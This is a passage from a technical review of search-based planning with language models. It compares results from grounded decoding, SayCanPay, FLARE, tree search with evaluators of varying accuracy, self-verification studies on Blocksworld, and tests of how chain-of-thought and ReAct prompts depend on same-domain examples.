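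They compared it with the same language model without grounding on simulated tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the two tabletop rows are for tasks that did not appear in the prompt or in training:

| Task | No grounding | Grounded, greedy | Grounded, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: arranging letters | 19 | 37 | 41 |
| Tabletop: blocks and bowls | 28 | 44 | 50 |
| Maze, easy | 96 | 100 | 100 |
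| Maze, medium | 87 | 93 | 97 |
| Maze, hard (over 100 steps) | 54 | 78 | 88 |

Feasibility scores helped most on the hard mazes, where they added 24 points, and beam search added another 10. The system sees the result of each command before choosing the next, so these gains don't show that it could write a long plan in advance. In a direct comparison, Grounded Decoding with beam search succeeded on 60% of tasks and SayCan on 64%, but SayCan used about 26 times as many tokens.

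Both systems estimate feasibility because a robot's surroundings are hard to describe in full. Huang and colleagues give the example of a block that the robot can't pick up because another block is on top of it. In a planning problem written in PDDL, a few lines of code can check this condition exactly, without a trained model.

### A beam search over plans

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, come closer to guided decoding for plans. Their system writes the whole plan before the robot acts, and a beam search keeps the three best partial plans. The language model proposes six or more candidates for each next action, and the system can score them in three ways:

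- "Say" is the language model's probability for the action.
- "Can" is the estimated probability that the action's preconditions hold.
- "Pay" is an estimate of how soon the action will lead to the goal. In training, the last action of a successful plan has a value of 1, and each earlier action is worth a fixed fraction of the one after it.

Can and Pay come from two small models that Hazra and colleagues trained for each environment on 400 to 800 plans, mostly from a planner that could already solve the problems. The language model, Vicuna 13B in the table below, had no extra training but was given three solved examples. A program replaced each action the language model wrote with the closest entry on a list of actions for that environment.

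The test problems were short, with averages of three to seven actions. Some resembled the training problems, while others had new colours, more objects or rooms, or new tasks. The table shows the percentage of plans that reached the goal:

| Task | Problems | Say, greedy | Say, beam | Say and Can, beam | Say, Can and Pay, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi moves | Familiar | 48 | 54 | 68 | 70 |
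| | Unfamiliar | 30 | 27 | 34 | 34 |
| Blocks in bowls | Familiar | 51 | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| | Unfamiliar | 30 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| BabyAI (fetching objects through locked doors) | Familiar | 62 | 72 | 94 | 94 |
| | Unfamiliar | 1 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| VirtualHome (household chores) | Familiar | 32 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| | Unfamiliar | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Beam search over the model's own probabilities improved results on familiar problems by 1 to 16 points, and the trained scores added up to 22 more. Results were much worse on unfamiliar problems, and the trained scores clearly hurt performance in the bowls task. With another language model, Flan-T5, beam search solved 96% of the unfamiliar bowls problems using probability alone, but 24% after Hazra and colleagues added Can and Pay. The small models that produce these scores had apparently learned about particular colours and layouts rather than the rules,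 so they rejected good actions.

Pay barely improved the success rate, but it made plans shorter. On familiar bowls problems, the share of plans that succeeded and were as short as the expert's rose from 42% to 56% when beam search used Pay as well as Can.

Even with perfect scores, guided decoding can't select an action that the model never proposes. Hazra and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with a program that always included the right action among three candidates. With greedy selection and all three scores, success rose from 50% to 92% on Tower of Hanoi and from 54% to 75% on the bowls task. The model's proposals had limited success here, as they did for tree of thoughts in Game of 24.

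### An argument that step-by-step scores can't plan

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that the trouble with step-by-step scoring goes deeper than poor scores. They treat chain of thought as a greedy policy, a rule that always takes the action with the best score at the current step, and prove three propositions about such rules:

1. Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If a score prefers action *a* to action *b* in some state, there is an environment in which *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward as large as you like.
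2. A wider beam doesn't fix this. For any beam width *B*, there is an environment with *B* + 1 attractive actions that lead nowhere and one unattractive action that leads to the reward. The beam fills up with the attractive ones and drops the right one at the first step.
3. Looking ahead can fix it. In some environments, every rule that uses only step-by-step scores earns nothing, while a rule that simulates what comes after each action earns the maximum.

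The second proposition applies to guided decoding if the correctness score does not depend on what comes later in the plan. Taking the logarithm of *E* turns the product into a sum of one score per step, and the beam search in the proposition ranks partial plans by this running sum.

The three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, shows how a score can mislead a search. Suppose a program scores each state by the number of goal conditions it meets. Picking up B and stacking it on C takes two actions and meets one condition. Moving C to the table also takes two actions and meets none, but it is how the shortest plan starts. A beam search that kept only the best state after two actions would choose B on C if that state was among its candidates, and would then have to take the tower apart.

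Looking ahead by a few actions doesn't help with this score. A two-action lookahead from the start would find a way to put B on C and choose it. No path meets both conditions in fewer than six actions, so the lookahead has to cover the whole of the shortest plan to show that moving C first is better.

### How far the propositions reach

The propositions are worst-case results. In each one, the environment is chosen to make the score fail, so they show that no fixed score works in every environment. They don't show how often a score fails in Blocksworld or any other domain.

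They also depend on the score containing no information about the future. If a score gave the exact number of actions left to the goal, greedy choice would find a shortest plan every time. Pay is an attempt to learn such an estimate, and classical planners often compute one from the formal rules. It therefore matters how much a model's score for a step reflects what happens later. Treating chain of thought as greedy assumes that the score reflects nothing about later steps, but a model can write about the consequences of several actions before it commits to one.

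In the proofs, a wrong first step also can't be undone. In Blocksworld, every action can be reversed, so stacking B on C too early adds four actions but still allows a valid plan. Other domains do have irreversible mistakes, and a limit on plan length can leave too few actions to recover even from a reversible one.

Lookahead has its own worst case. Wang and colleagues prove that if a rule looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps, its loss can be at least

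R_max × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. For a 16-step task and a three-step lookahead, the loss can be three times the largest reward. There is also a slip in how they count. The proof of the third proposition calls its lookahead "one-step", but it adds up two rewards, which is a two-step lookahead by the definition they use for this formula.

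### The evidence from graphs and household tasks

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on question answering over knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director, and the model answers a question by following these links. For each question, they supplied a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer.

The FLARE paper compared four ways of choosing the next link. "Single step" takes the link with the best score, and beam search keeps eight paths. Lookahead simulates two steps for each option. FLARE, the paper's own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search, as RAP does. At each decision it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, with at most eight candidate actions per state, and a language model scores each simulated path as a whole. FLARE passes these scores back to the earlier actions, takes only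 the best first action, then plans again from the new state.

The table shows the percentage correct on the three benchmarks, averaged over four language models and two agent systems. The last two rows describe the choices the methods made along the way. A "trap" is a first step that scores well but leads to a worse part of the graph.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
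| CWQ (usually 2–4 links) | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP (1–2 links) | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA (varied, more complex) | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| Traps chosen at the first step | 55.6 | 71.9 | 23.6 | 17.8 |
| Recovery after a first mistake | 5.4 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 29.7 |

FLARE scored highest with every model. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. Beam search gave better answers than single-step choice but fell into more traps, which fits the second proposition.

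Wang and colleagues also forced every method to take the same first step. The methods did about equally well after a correct step, and all of them failed after a trap. Those failures follow partly from the definition of a trap, which includes steps that put the answer out of reach.

The paths are much shorter than the plans in most planning tests. The supplied graph also contains only links that exist, so the model never has to work out whether a step is legal, which was a major source of failure when tree of thoughts had to propose its own actions. The results are good evidence that looking ahead helps a model choose among legal steps, but they don't show whether a model could look ahead accurately from a written description of the rules.

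Graph-constrained reasoning, another method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, supports the idea of restricting what a model can write. It lets the model write only paths that exist in the graph, and it scored 75.8% on CWQ and 92.2% on WebQSP. FLARE's best averages for one agent system and model were 79.1% and 93.9%. Wang and colleagues took the figures for graph-constrained reasoning from earlier work, so the conditions may differ.

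Their only test with action sequences resembling plans used ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. The agents used GPT-4o mini and attempted 200 tasks. These are the success rates:

| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning and actions | 61.3 |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7 |
| ReAct with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting | 77.4 |
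| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8 |

Beam search added about 5 points and FLARE about 16, so they ranked in the same order as on the graph questions. But FLARE beat the trained agent by only 0.4 points, less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent has only partial lookahead, because it does not explicitly simulate and compare futures while it acts. The agent's score suggests that a model can learn much of what the search provides.

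## Can a language model judge an unfinished plan?

Tree of thoughts and guided decoding both depend on an evaluator that scores partial or finished solutions, usually the language model itself. When the model rates a bad partial plan above a good one, the search extends the bad one, and extra computation helps only if the search later returns to the good one.

Judging an unfinished plan means assessing its legality and its promise. The plan is legal so far if each action's preconditions hold at the point where the action occurs, which the rules and the starting state determine. Its promise is whether it can still reach the goal and how many more actions it needs. Promise is harder to judge because it depends on actions that aren't in the plan yet.

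### How mistakes add up

Suppose one path leads to the goal, and the evaluator judges each step along it correctly with probability 0.95. After *T* steps, the search still keeps that path with probability 0.95^*T*. That is 86% for the three steps of a Game of 24 puzzle and 44% for a 16-action Blocksworld plan. To keep a 16-step path 90% of the time, the evaluator would have to be about 99.3% accurate at each step.

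This calculation treats every wrong judgement as fatal, which is often too pessimistic. A search that keeps five partial plans can still extend the right one if the model ranks it fourth, and a depth-first search can return to a plan it has left. The calculation also assumes a single right path, but many problems have several valid plans, so a search can still succeed after the evaluator wrongly rejects some of them. The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the model always proposes the right step.

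It also assumes that the errors are independent. If they are, taking the majority of three ratings for each step raises the accuracy of a judgement from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of surviving 16 steps from 44% to 89%. But if the model has misunderstood a rule, all three ratings will probably contain the same mistake.

### How accurate does an evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this by varying the evaluator's accuracy directly. An open model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries in the language SQL, for two benchmarks called Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K maths problems. An evaluator scored the programs, and one of three methods used the scores:

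- Re-ranking samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction revises a complete program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

To simulate an evaluator of known quality, they computed a true score *s* between 0 and 1 from the correct answer. The simulated evaluator returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when τ was 0.8 or lower. Its results rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake them. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ increased.

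One test measured how often real models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76.5% of the time on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 scored 67.0%, 64.3% and 72.1%, and CodeLlama-13B scored close to 50% on Bird.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and with a simulated perfect evaluator. A single greedy answer solved 62.3% on Spider, 16.0% on Bird and 39.4% on GSM8K.

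| Evaluator | Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Re-ranking | 58.3 | 18.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tree search | 56.2 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 that sees the program's output | Re-ranking | 67.0 | 22.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 that sees the program's output | Tree search | 66.0 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Perfect | Re-ranking | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Perfect | Tree search | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

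With GPT-3.5, tree search had no statistically significant advantage over re-ranking on any benchmark, and the GSM8K figures for tree search come from only 100 problems. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. On Bird, it took an average of 405 seconds per problem, compared with 24 seconds for re-ranking.

Chen and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet accurate enough for tree search to be worthwhile. Their evidence is weaker for maths than for SQL, because GPT-4-Turbo was more than 90% accurate on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, but was too expensive for them to use in the full tests.

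The experiments also provide little evidence about judging unfinished work, because their tree search never scored any. Whenever it added a step, CodeLlama completed the program several times, and the evaluator scored the finished versions. This accounts for most of the extra running time. Scoring partial programs could have saved that time, but the models struggled to do so in a preliminary test.

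The 90% figure may not carry over to planning, since SQL and maths programs have few steps and a long plan gives the evaluator more chances to make mistakes. But an illegal action is the planning equivalent of a SQL query that won't run, and CodeLlama often chose such queries. When a program discarded them, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider rose from 67.0% to 84.8%, and it reached 90.0% when the evaluator was also given the query's results.

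### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and then check them. The planning prompt included one solved example. The checking prompt included the domain description but no solved example, and asked whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 judged a plan invalid, it tried again with the feedback, for up to 15 rounds.

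GPT-4 solved 40 problems without checking, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when the validator VAL checked them. At the end of the self-checking runs, 45 plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them. It had rejected only one of the 55 valid plans.

The design of the test inflates GPT-4's 84% approval rate for bad plans, which makes GPT-4 look almost useless as a judge. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the final 100 plans don't include the bad ones it rejected along the way. If a judge sees many bad plans, most of the mistakes in its final verdicts will be approvals of bad plans, even if it approves only some of those it sees.

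A later study used a fixed set of 500 plans, which avoids this problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld and three other tasks:

- Game of 24.
- Graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words, such as "succumb" for an action.

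The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4 approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one. "With reasoning" means the prompt asked for a chain of thought before the verdict.

| Task | Approved wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Approved wrong answers, with reasoning | Rejected right answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Graph colouring | 7 | 96 | 11 | 60 |
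| Blocksworld | 19 | 15 | 8 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 97 | 3 | 73 |

In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 approved 19% of the bad plans, well below the earlier 84%. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected nearly every valid plan, although checking a plan there takes the same logical steps. This suggests that GPT-4's judgement depended heavily on familiar words. For a new domain with unfamiliar names, the Mystery result may be the better guide.

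These errors matter more when most of the candidate plans are bad. At the Blocksworld error rates for judging without reasoning, about three quarters of the approved plans are valid if 40% of all plans are valid, but only about a third are if 10% of all plans are valid. Tree search is usually closer to the second case, because most of the possible next actions don't help reach the goal.

The next table shows the share of 100 problems solved, in per cent, when GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to correct its answers:

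| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | GPT-4 checks, with reasoning | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 53 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Self-checking lowered GPT-4's performance on three of the four tasks, because it rejected right answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Having GPT-4 reason before giving its verdict nearly closed the gap in Game of 24 but didn't help in Blocksworld, where it approved fewer bad plans but rejected more good ones. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had already found that GPT-4 was no better at checking graph colourings than at producing them.

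In the 2025 study, a majority vote over 15 whole plans solved 42% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, compared with 40% for a single plan, so voting made no clear difference there either.

Another of its results casts doubt on how much GPT-4's ratings of partial solutions contributed to tree of thoughts' best-known success, on the Game of 24. For about the cost of one tree search on a puzzle, Stechly and colleagues could collect 150 direct answers and use a program to look for a correct one. This solved 70% of the puzzles, close to the 74% for tree of thoughts. The best of 100 direct answers had solved only 33% in the original tests, so the two teams may have used versions of GPT-4 with different abilities.

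### Checking one action at a time

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so many people expected self-checking to work. Stechly and colleagues argue that this difference in difficulty is a fact about algorithms and need not hold for a language model if the model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data. But a model can also follow the checking algorithm in writing, by noting the state after each action in the plan.

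Bohnet and colleagues got their large gains from self-checking by prompting the model to copy each action's preconditions from the domain description, check them against the current state and write down the resulting state. In one example, the model's plan put block 3 on block 2 and block 5 on block 3, then tried to pick up block 2. The check caught the mistake at the ninth action because the written state showed that block 2 was no longer clear.

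One experiment removed parts of the checking prompt to see which mattered, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 56% of them before any checking.

| What the checking prompt contained | Solved after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure and eight worked checks | 79.7 |
| Rules and three-step procedure | 79.5 |
| Three-step procedure without the rules | 74.4 |
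| An instruction to verify every action | 64.0 |
| An instruction to check the plan with a chain of thought | 57.5 |

Worked examples made no difference to how well the model checked plans, so it could do this from the domain description alone. It still needed 16 solved problems to write plans. A general request to reason about the plan barely helped, which may partly explain GPT-4's poor results in the earlier studies.

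The gain from self-checking also depended on the notation. When Bohnet and colleagues reused the prompts from the Arizona State studies, asking for a chain of thought, self-checking raised Gemini's score from 20.3% to 29.7% on problems in English and from 39.2% to 65.0% on problems in PDDL.

The rules-only check also worked in Logistics, where it raised the model's score from 60.7% to 93.2%, close to the 95.0% it reached with VAL's verdicts. On the 1,000 test problems with three to seven blocks, the model scored 79.5% with the rules-only check and 92.7% with VAL.

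This procedure also suits unfinished plans, at least for legality, since the model can stop after any action and check whether every action so far was allowed. It doesn't show how close the plan is to the goal.

### Four parts of the job in Blocksworld

Before running their full tree search, Hamm and Ajanovic tested Qwen3 14B separately on the tasks that the search would require. A program supplied the correct answers. The table shows the number right out of 50, with problems in English and the model's thinking mode off or on:

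| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| List every legal action | 1 | 48 |
| Name a next action that is legal | 23 | 43 |
| Name a next action that starts a shortest plan | 12 | 34 |
| Predict the states after several actions, in one answer | 34 | 44 |
| Predict the state after one action at a time | 32 | 45 |
| Judge whether a plan reaches the goal | 48 | 48 |
| Judge whether a state is novel | 26 | 50 |
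| Judge novelty when no state is a repeat | 0 | 1 |

Thinking mode made the largest difference to listing legal actions, which requires checking every block. It made no difference to goal checking, which the model already did well. The goal-checking test was fairly easy, however, because the wrong plans were random sequences of actions. In a real search, the wrong plans come from the model and often look nearly right.

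The model did worse when it had to name one useful action than when it had to list them all, even with thinking on. On the one-action task, the added example about picking up and unstacking raised the number of legal choices from 43 to 50, and the number that started a shortest plan from 34 to 46. Choosing an action that starts a shortest plan is close to judging how promising an unfinished plan is, so a small model can do this well on small Blocksworld problems once it gets the rules right.

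The last two rows of the table suggest that the model treated any state that wasn't an exact repeat as novel. By the classical measure, a state can fail to be novel even if it has not occurred before. In thinking mode, the model was perfect on the ordinary test, where most of the states to discard were exact repeats, but it failed almost every time when none of them were.

With thinking on, the model predicted single states correctly 90% of the time. If errors compounded at that rate, a path would still be correct 66% of the time after four actions and 43% of the time after eight. Yet the version of the search that made this prediction in a separate call solved 45 of 50 problems, each solvable in at most eight actions. The prompts may have differed between the two tests, but the search probably also recovered from many errors by trying other branches.

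### Two planning abilities

Blocksworld is a small, familiar domain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used a broader test, ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions about 13 domains. Each of its eight tasks isolates one part of planning, such as listing the legal actions or finding the first illegal step in a plan. The researchers tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

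They wanted to know whether the tasks measure one planning ability or several. For this they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a right answer is

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

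where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance on one factor and a 20% chance on the other, it answers correctly only 18% of the time.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out whether an action is legal and what it changes. Structural enumeration is answering questions about everything that could happen from a given state, such as whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become legal, and which facts must hold at some point in every valid plan (landmarks, in planning terminology).

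In a regression across models, operational reasoning rose strongly with model size (a coefficient of 4.34) and with chain of thought (1.81). The corresponding coefficients for structural enumeration were 0.07 and −0.39.

The evidence for two separate abilities is good but not overwhelming. A model that assumes one ability correctly predicted 84.7% of the answers held back for testing, and a model that assumes two predicted 86.1%. The two-ability model also did better on standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

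The table shows Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy, in per cent, on six of the tasks with chain of thought. In the last column, the prompt also contained a correct and complete list of what was reachable.

| Task | Ability | Chain of thought | With the list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first illegal step in a plan | Operational | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Say what an action changes | Operational | 76.2 | 74.6 |
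| List every legal action | Operational | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| Reachable facts | Structural | 56.9 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks | Structural | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Reachable actions | Structural | 6.9 | 10.0 |

The high score for finding an illegal step agrees with the results of Bohnet and colleagues. The 39.2% for listing legal actions is much lower than the 48 out of 50 (96%) that a smaller model achieved in Blocksworld, so success in Blocksworld is a poor guide to other domains.

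The question of whether an unfinished plan can still succeed hardly arises in Blocksworld, because every action is reversible and no legal state is a dead end. In a domain where a truck can run out of fuel, for example, the evaluator has to recognise states from which the goal cannot be reached, and this is the ability that barely improved with model size or longer reasoning.

An evaluator's task is easier than the one these scores measure, because it judges a candidate instead of producing one. Huang and colleagues also asked the questions in a yes-or-no format, where guessing would give 50%. With chain of thought, average accuracy was 77% for reachable facts, 78% for landmarks and 63% for reachable actions. All three are well below the 90% that tree search needed in the SQL and maths tests.

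In another condition, called scratchpad, each model worked as an agent and used files to help it search. The files held the states still to explore, the states it had visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. For seven of the eight models on which it ran properly, this did no better overall than chain of thought. Many of the failures were incomplete lists after several rounds of updating these files. In tree of thoughts, a program keeps these records, so the result applies most directly to models that manage their own search.

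The study has no large commercial models, which may be better at structural questions.

### Scoring work in progress

A more hopeful result comes from agents that work on computers and robots. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that models are better judges than their verdicts suggest, because a single verdict discards much of the information in the model's output. A model rating two attempts on a scale of 1 to 5 may give both a 5, but it also assigns a probability to every possible rating. If it puts 70% on 5 and 30% on 4 for one attempt, and 55% on 5 and 45% on 4 for the other, the average ratings are 4.7 and 4.55, which breaks the tie.

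They use this average as the score, and repeat it over several criteria and several runs:

*R* = (1 / *CK*) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(*v*_g) φ(*v*_g),

where *C* is the number of criteria, *K* the number of repeats, p(*v*_g) the probability of rating *v*_g and φ(*v*_g) its numerical value. In one comparison between a correct and an incorrect attempt at speeding up a database query, an ordinary judge produced a tie in 88 of 100 runs. The averaged score on a 20-point scale favoured the correct attempt in 77 of 100.

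On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, finer scales raised the judge's accuracy at picking the better of two attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using three criteria raised it to 78.3%. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks with one attempt and 86.5% when the judge chose among five. Perfect choices would have given 92.1%, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

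This doesn't contradict the 90% threshold for tree search. Choosing among finished attempts is re-ranking, which makes only one decision, at the end, so errors can't build up along a path.

Kwok and colleagues also had the judge rate the unfinished work after each step of a Terminal-Bench run. The ratings tended to rise as a run went on, whether or not it succeeded. The rank correlation between a step's position and its rating was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones.

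They interpret the ratings as an estimate of progress, but the small gap between the two figures is a problem for a search. A score that only counted steps would have a correlation of 1 in every run, including the failures. A search needs a score that predicts which of two unfinished attempts will succeed, and the correlation does not measure that. In the three-block problem, stacking B on C early looks like progress but makes the plan longer.

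Their robot experiments are better evidence. The judge compared pairs of videos of robots following the same instruction and picked the one showing more progress. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary judge using the same model. They also used ratings of partial attempts as rewards when training a robot to handle a ketchup bottle. This cut the number of steps needed to reach a given success rate by a factor of about 1.8, which would be unlikely if the ratings contained no information about progress.

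In all of these tasks, the judge could see what had happened from the computer's output or the video. A written plan contains only the names of the actions, so a model has to work out each resulting state before it can judge how far the plan has progressed.

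## How much depends on examples from the same domain?

In most of the successful planning experiments so far, the prompt included solved problems from the same domain as well as the rules. RAP's prompts included four solved Blocksworld problems, and the prompt Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini included 16. A user with a new domain has no such examples, so it matters how much of the success came from them.

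### What a solved example can supply

A solved Blocksworld problem can help a model in four ways:

- Output format. The example shows how to write an action, such as `(unstack C A)`, so that a validator can read it.
- The meaning of the rules. An example that unstacks a block from another block makes clear that "pick up" applies only to blocks on the table. Hamm and Ajanovic got this benefit from a one-rule hint, without a solved problem.
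- A procedure. The example may show a general way to solve such problems, such as putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up.
- A near-copy of the answer. If the example builds a tower from A, B and C, and the test asks for the same tower with D, E and F, the model only has to change the letters.

A user can explain a format or clarify a rule in a sentence or two. Supplying a procedure requires knowing how to solve problems in the domain, and supplying near-copies requires a solved problem that resembles each new one.

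Supporters of chain-of-thought prompts usually say that worked examples teach the model a procedure, which it then applies to new problems. Sceptics say that the model imitates the examples and succeeds only when the test problem looks like them. If the supporters are right, the model should also solve problems that differ from the examples, such as a taller tower or a closely related task, whereas if the sceptics are right, it should fail on them.

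### Prompts from general to specific

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly and colleagues wrote a series of chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld. All of them stated the rules, and each was suited to a narrower set of problems than the one before:

1. "Let's think step by step" applies to any problem.
2. The "progression proof" applies to any PDDL domain. Its examples list the state before each action, the reason the action is legal and the state afterwards.
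3. The "universal algorithm" applies to all of Blocksworld. Its examples put every block on the table and then build the goal. The resulting plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest.
4. The "stacking prompt" applies when all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower.
5. The "lexicographic" prompt applies only to such towers in alphabetical order, such as A, B, C.

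"Chain of Thoughtlessness? An Analysis of CoT in Planning" first tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with each prompt on the block-stacking problems that prompt was meant for. The reasoning in the prompts' examples made a meaningful difference only on the narrowest sets of problems, where a model can succeed by putting the block with the next letter on top until none are left.

They then tried all but the alphabetical prompt on the same 261 single-tower problems as in their voting test, where every block starts on the table. The towers had 3 to 20 blocks, while the stacking prompt's examples had two or three. The table shows the percentage of valid plans, including prompts whose examples had plans but no reasoning:

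| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Tower examples, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 solved 10 problems with the rules alone and 155 with the stacking prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the stacking prompt, the most specific one, came close to the full gain, but in their figures the universal algorithm did better than this suggests. With the universal algorithm, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo scored within eight points of their stacking results, and Claude scored 12.6 points higher than it did with the stacking prompt.

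The near-copies did little by themselves. GPT-4 solved 8.8% of the problems when given tower examples without reasoning, and 59.3% when the examples included reasoning. The progression proof and the universal algorithm both used general Blocksworld examples, but the universal algorithm did far better. Its examples show how to solve the problem, while those in the progression proof show only why each step is legal. Both comparisons suggest that the models used the procedure in the examples.

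However, the models used the universal algorithm only in part. It also covers problems that begin with towers to dismantle, and it made no meaningful difference on those. Problems where every block starts on the table require no dismantling, so the models had probably learned how to build a tower but not how to take one apart reliably.

### Taller towers

For every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, and chain of thought gave no lasting benefit beyond a few blocks. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns, since the procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for three. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem.

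The decline is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because accuracy would also fall if a model had learned the procedure but carried it out imperfectly. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, so the examples needed two or four actions and the tallest towers needed 38. A model that followed the right procedure but made a mistake in 2% of its actions would build 92% of the three-block towers and 46% of the 20-block ones.

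Voting didn't help with taller towers either. Stechly and colleagues also tried self-consistency with the tower examples that had no reasoning, taking a vote over five samples. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 18.0% to 15.7% and Claude's from 15.7% to 14.9%.

### Changing the examples in a household game

A more direct test of imitation is to change the examples and keep the test problems the same. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) did this for ReAct agents, which alternate reasoning and actions, in the household game ALFWorld. The game has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, cleaning one, heating one, cooling one, examining one, and putting two objects somewhere. The original ReAct prompt contains two solved examples of the same type as the test task.

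Verma and colleagues tested the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 tasks and the other two models on 60. The table shows the percentage completed:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (original) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Same type, with the shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
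| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | – | 23.3 | 50.0 |

The dash marks a prompt that was too long for the model.

With two examples of another type, every model scored below 7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude did as well with one example of the right type as with two, but GPT-3.5 Instruct succeeded less than half as often with one.

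In the synonym test, "cabinet" became "cupboard" in the examples but not in the game. A model that copied names from the examples would send commands that the game doesn't recognise, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6%. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude did much better, so not every model was copying names.

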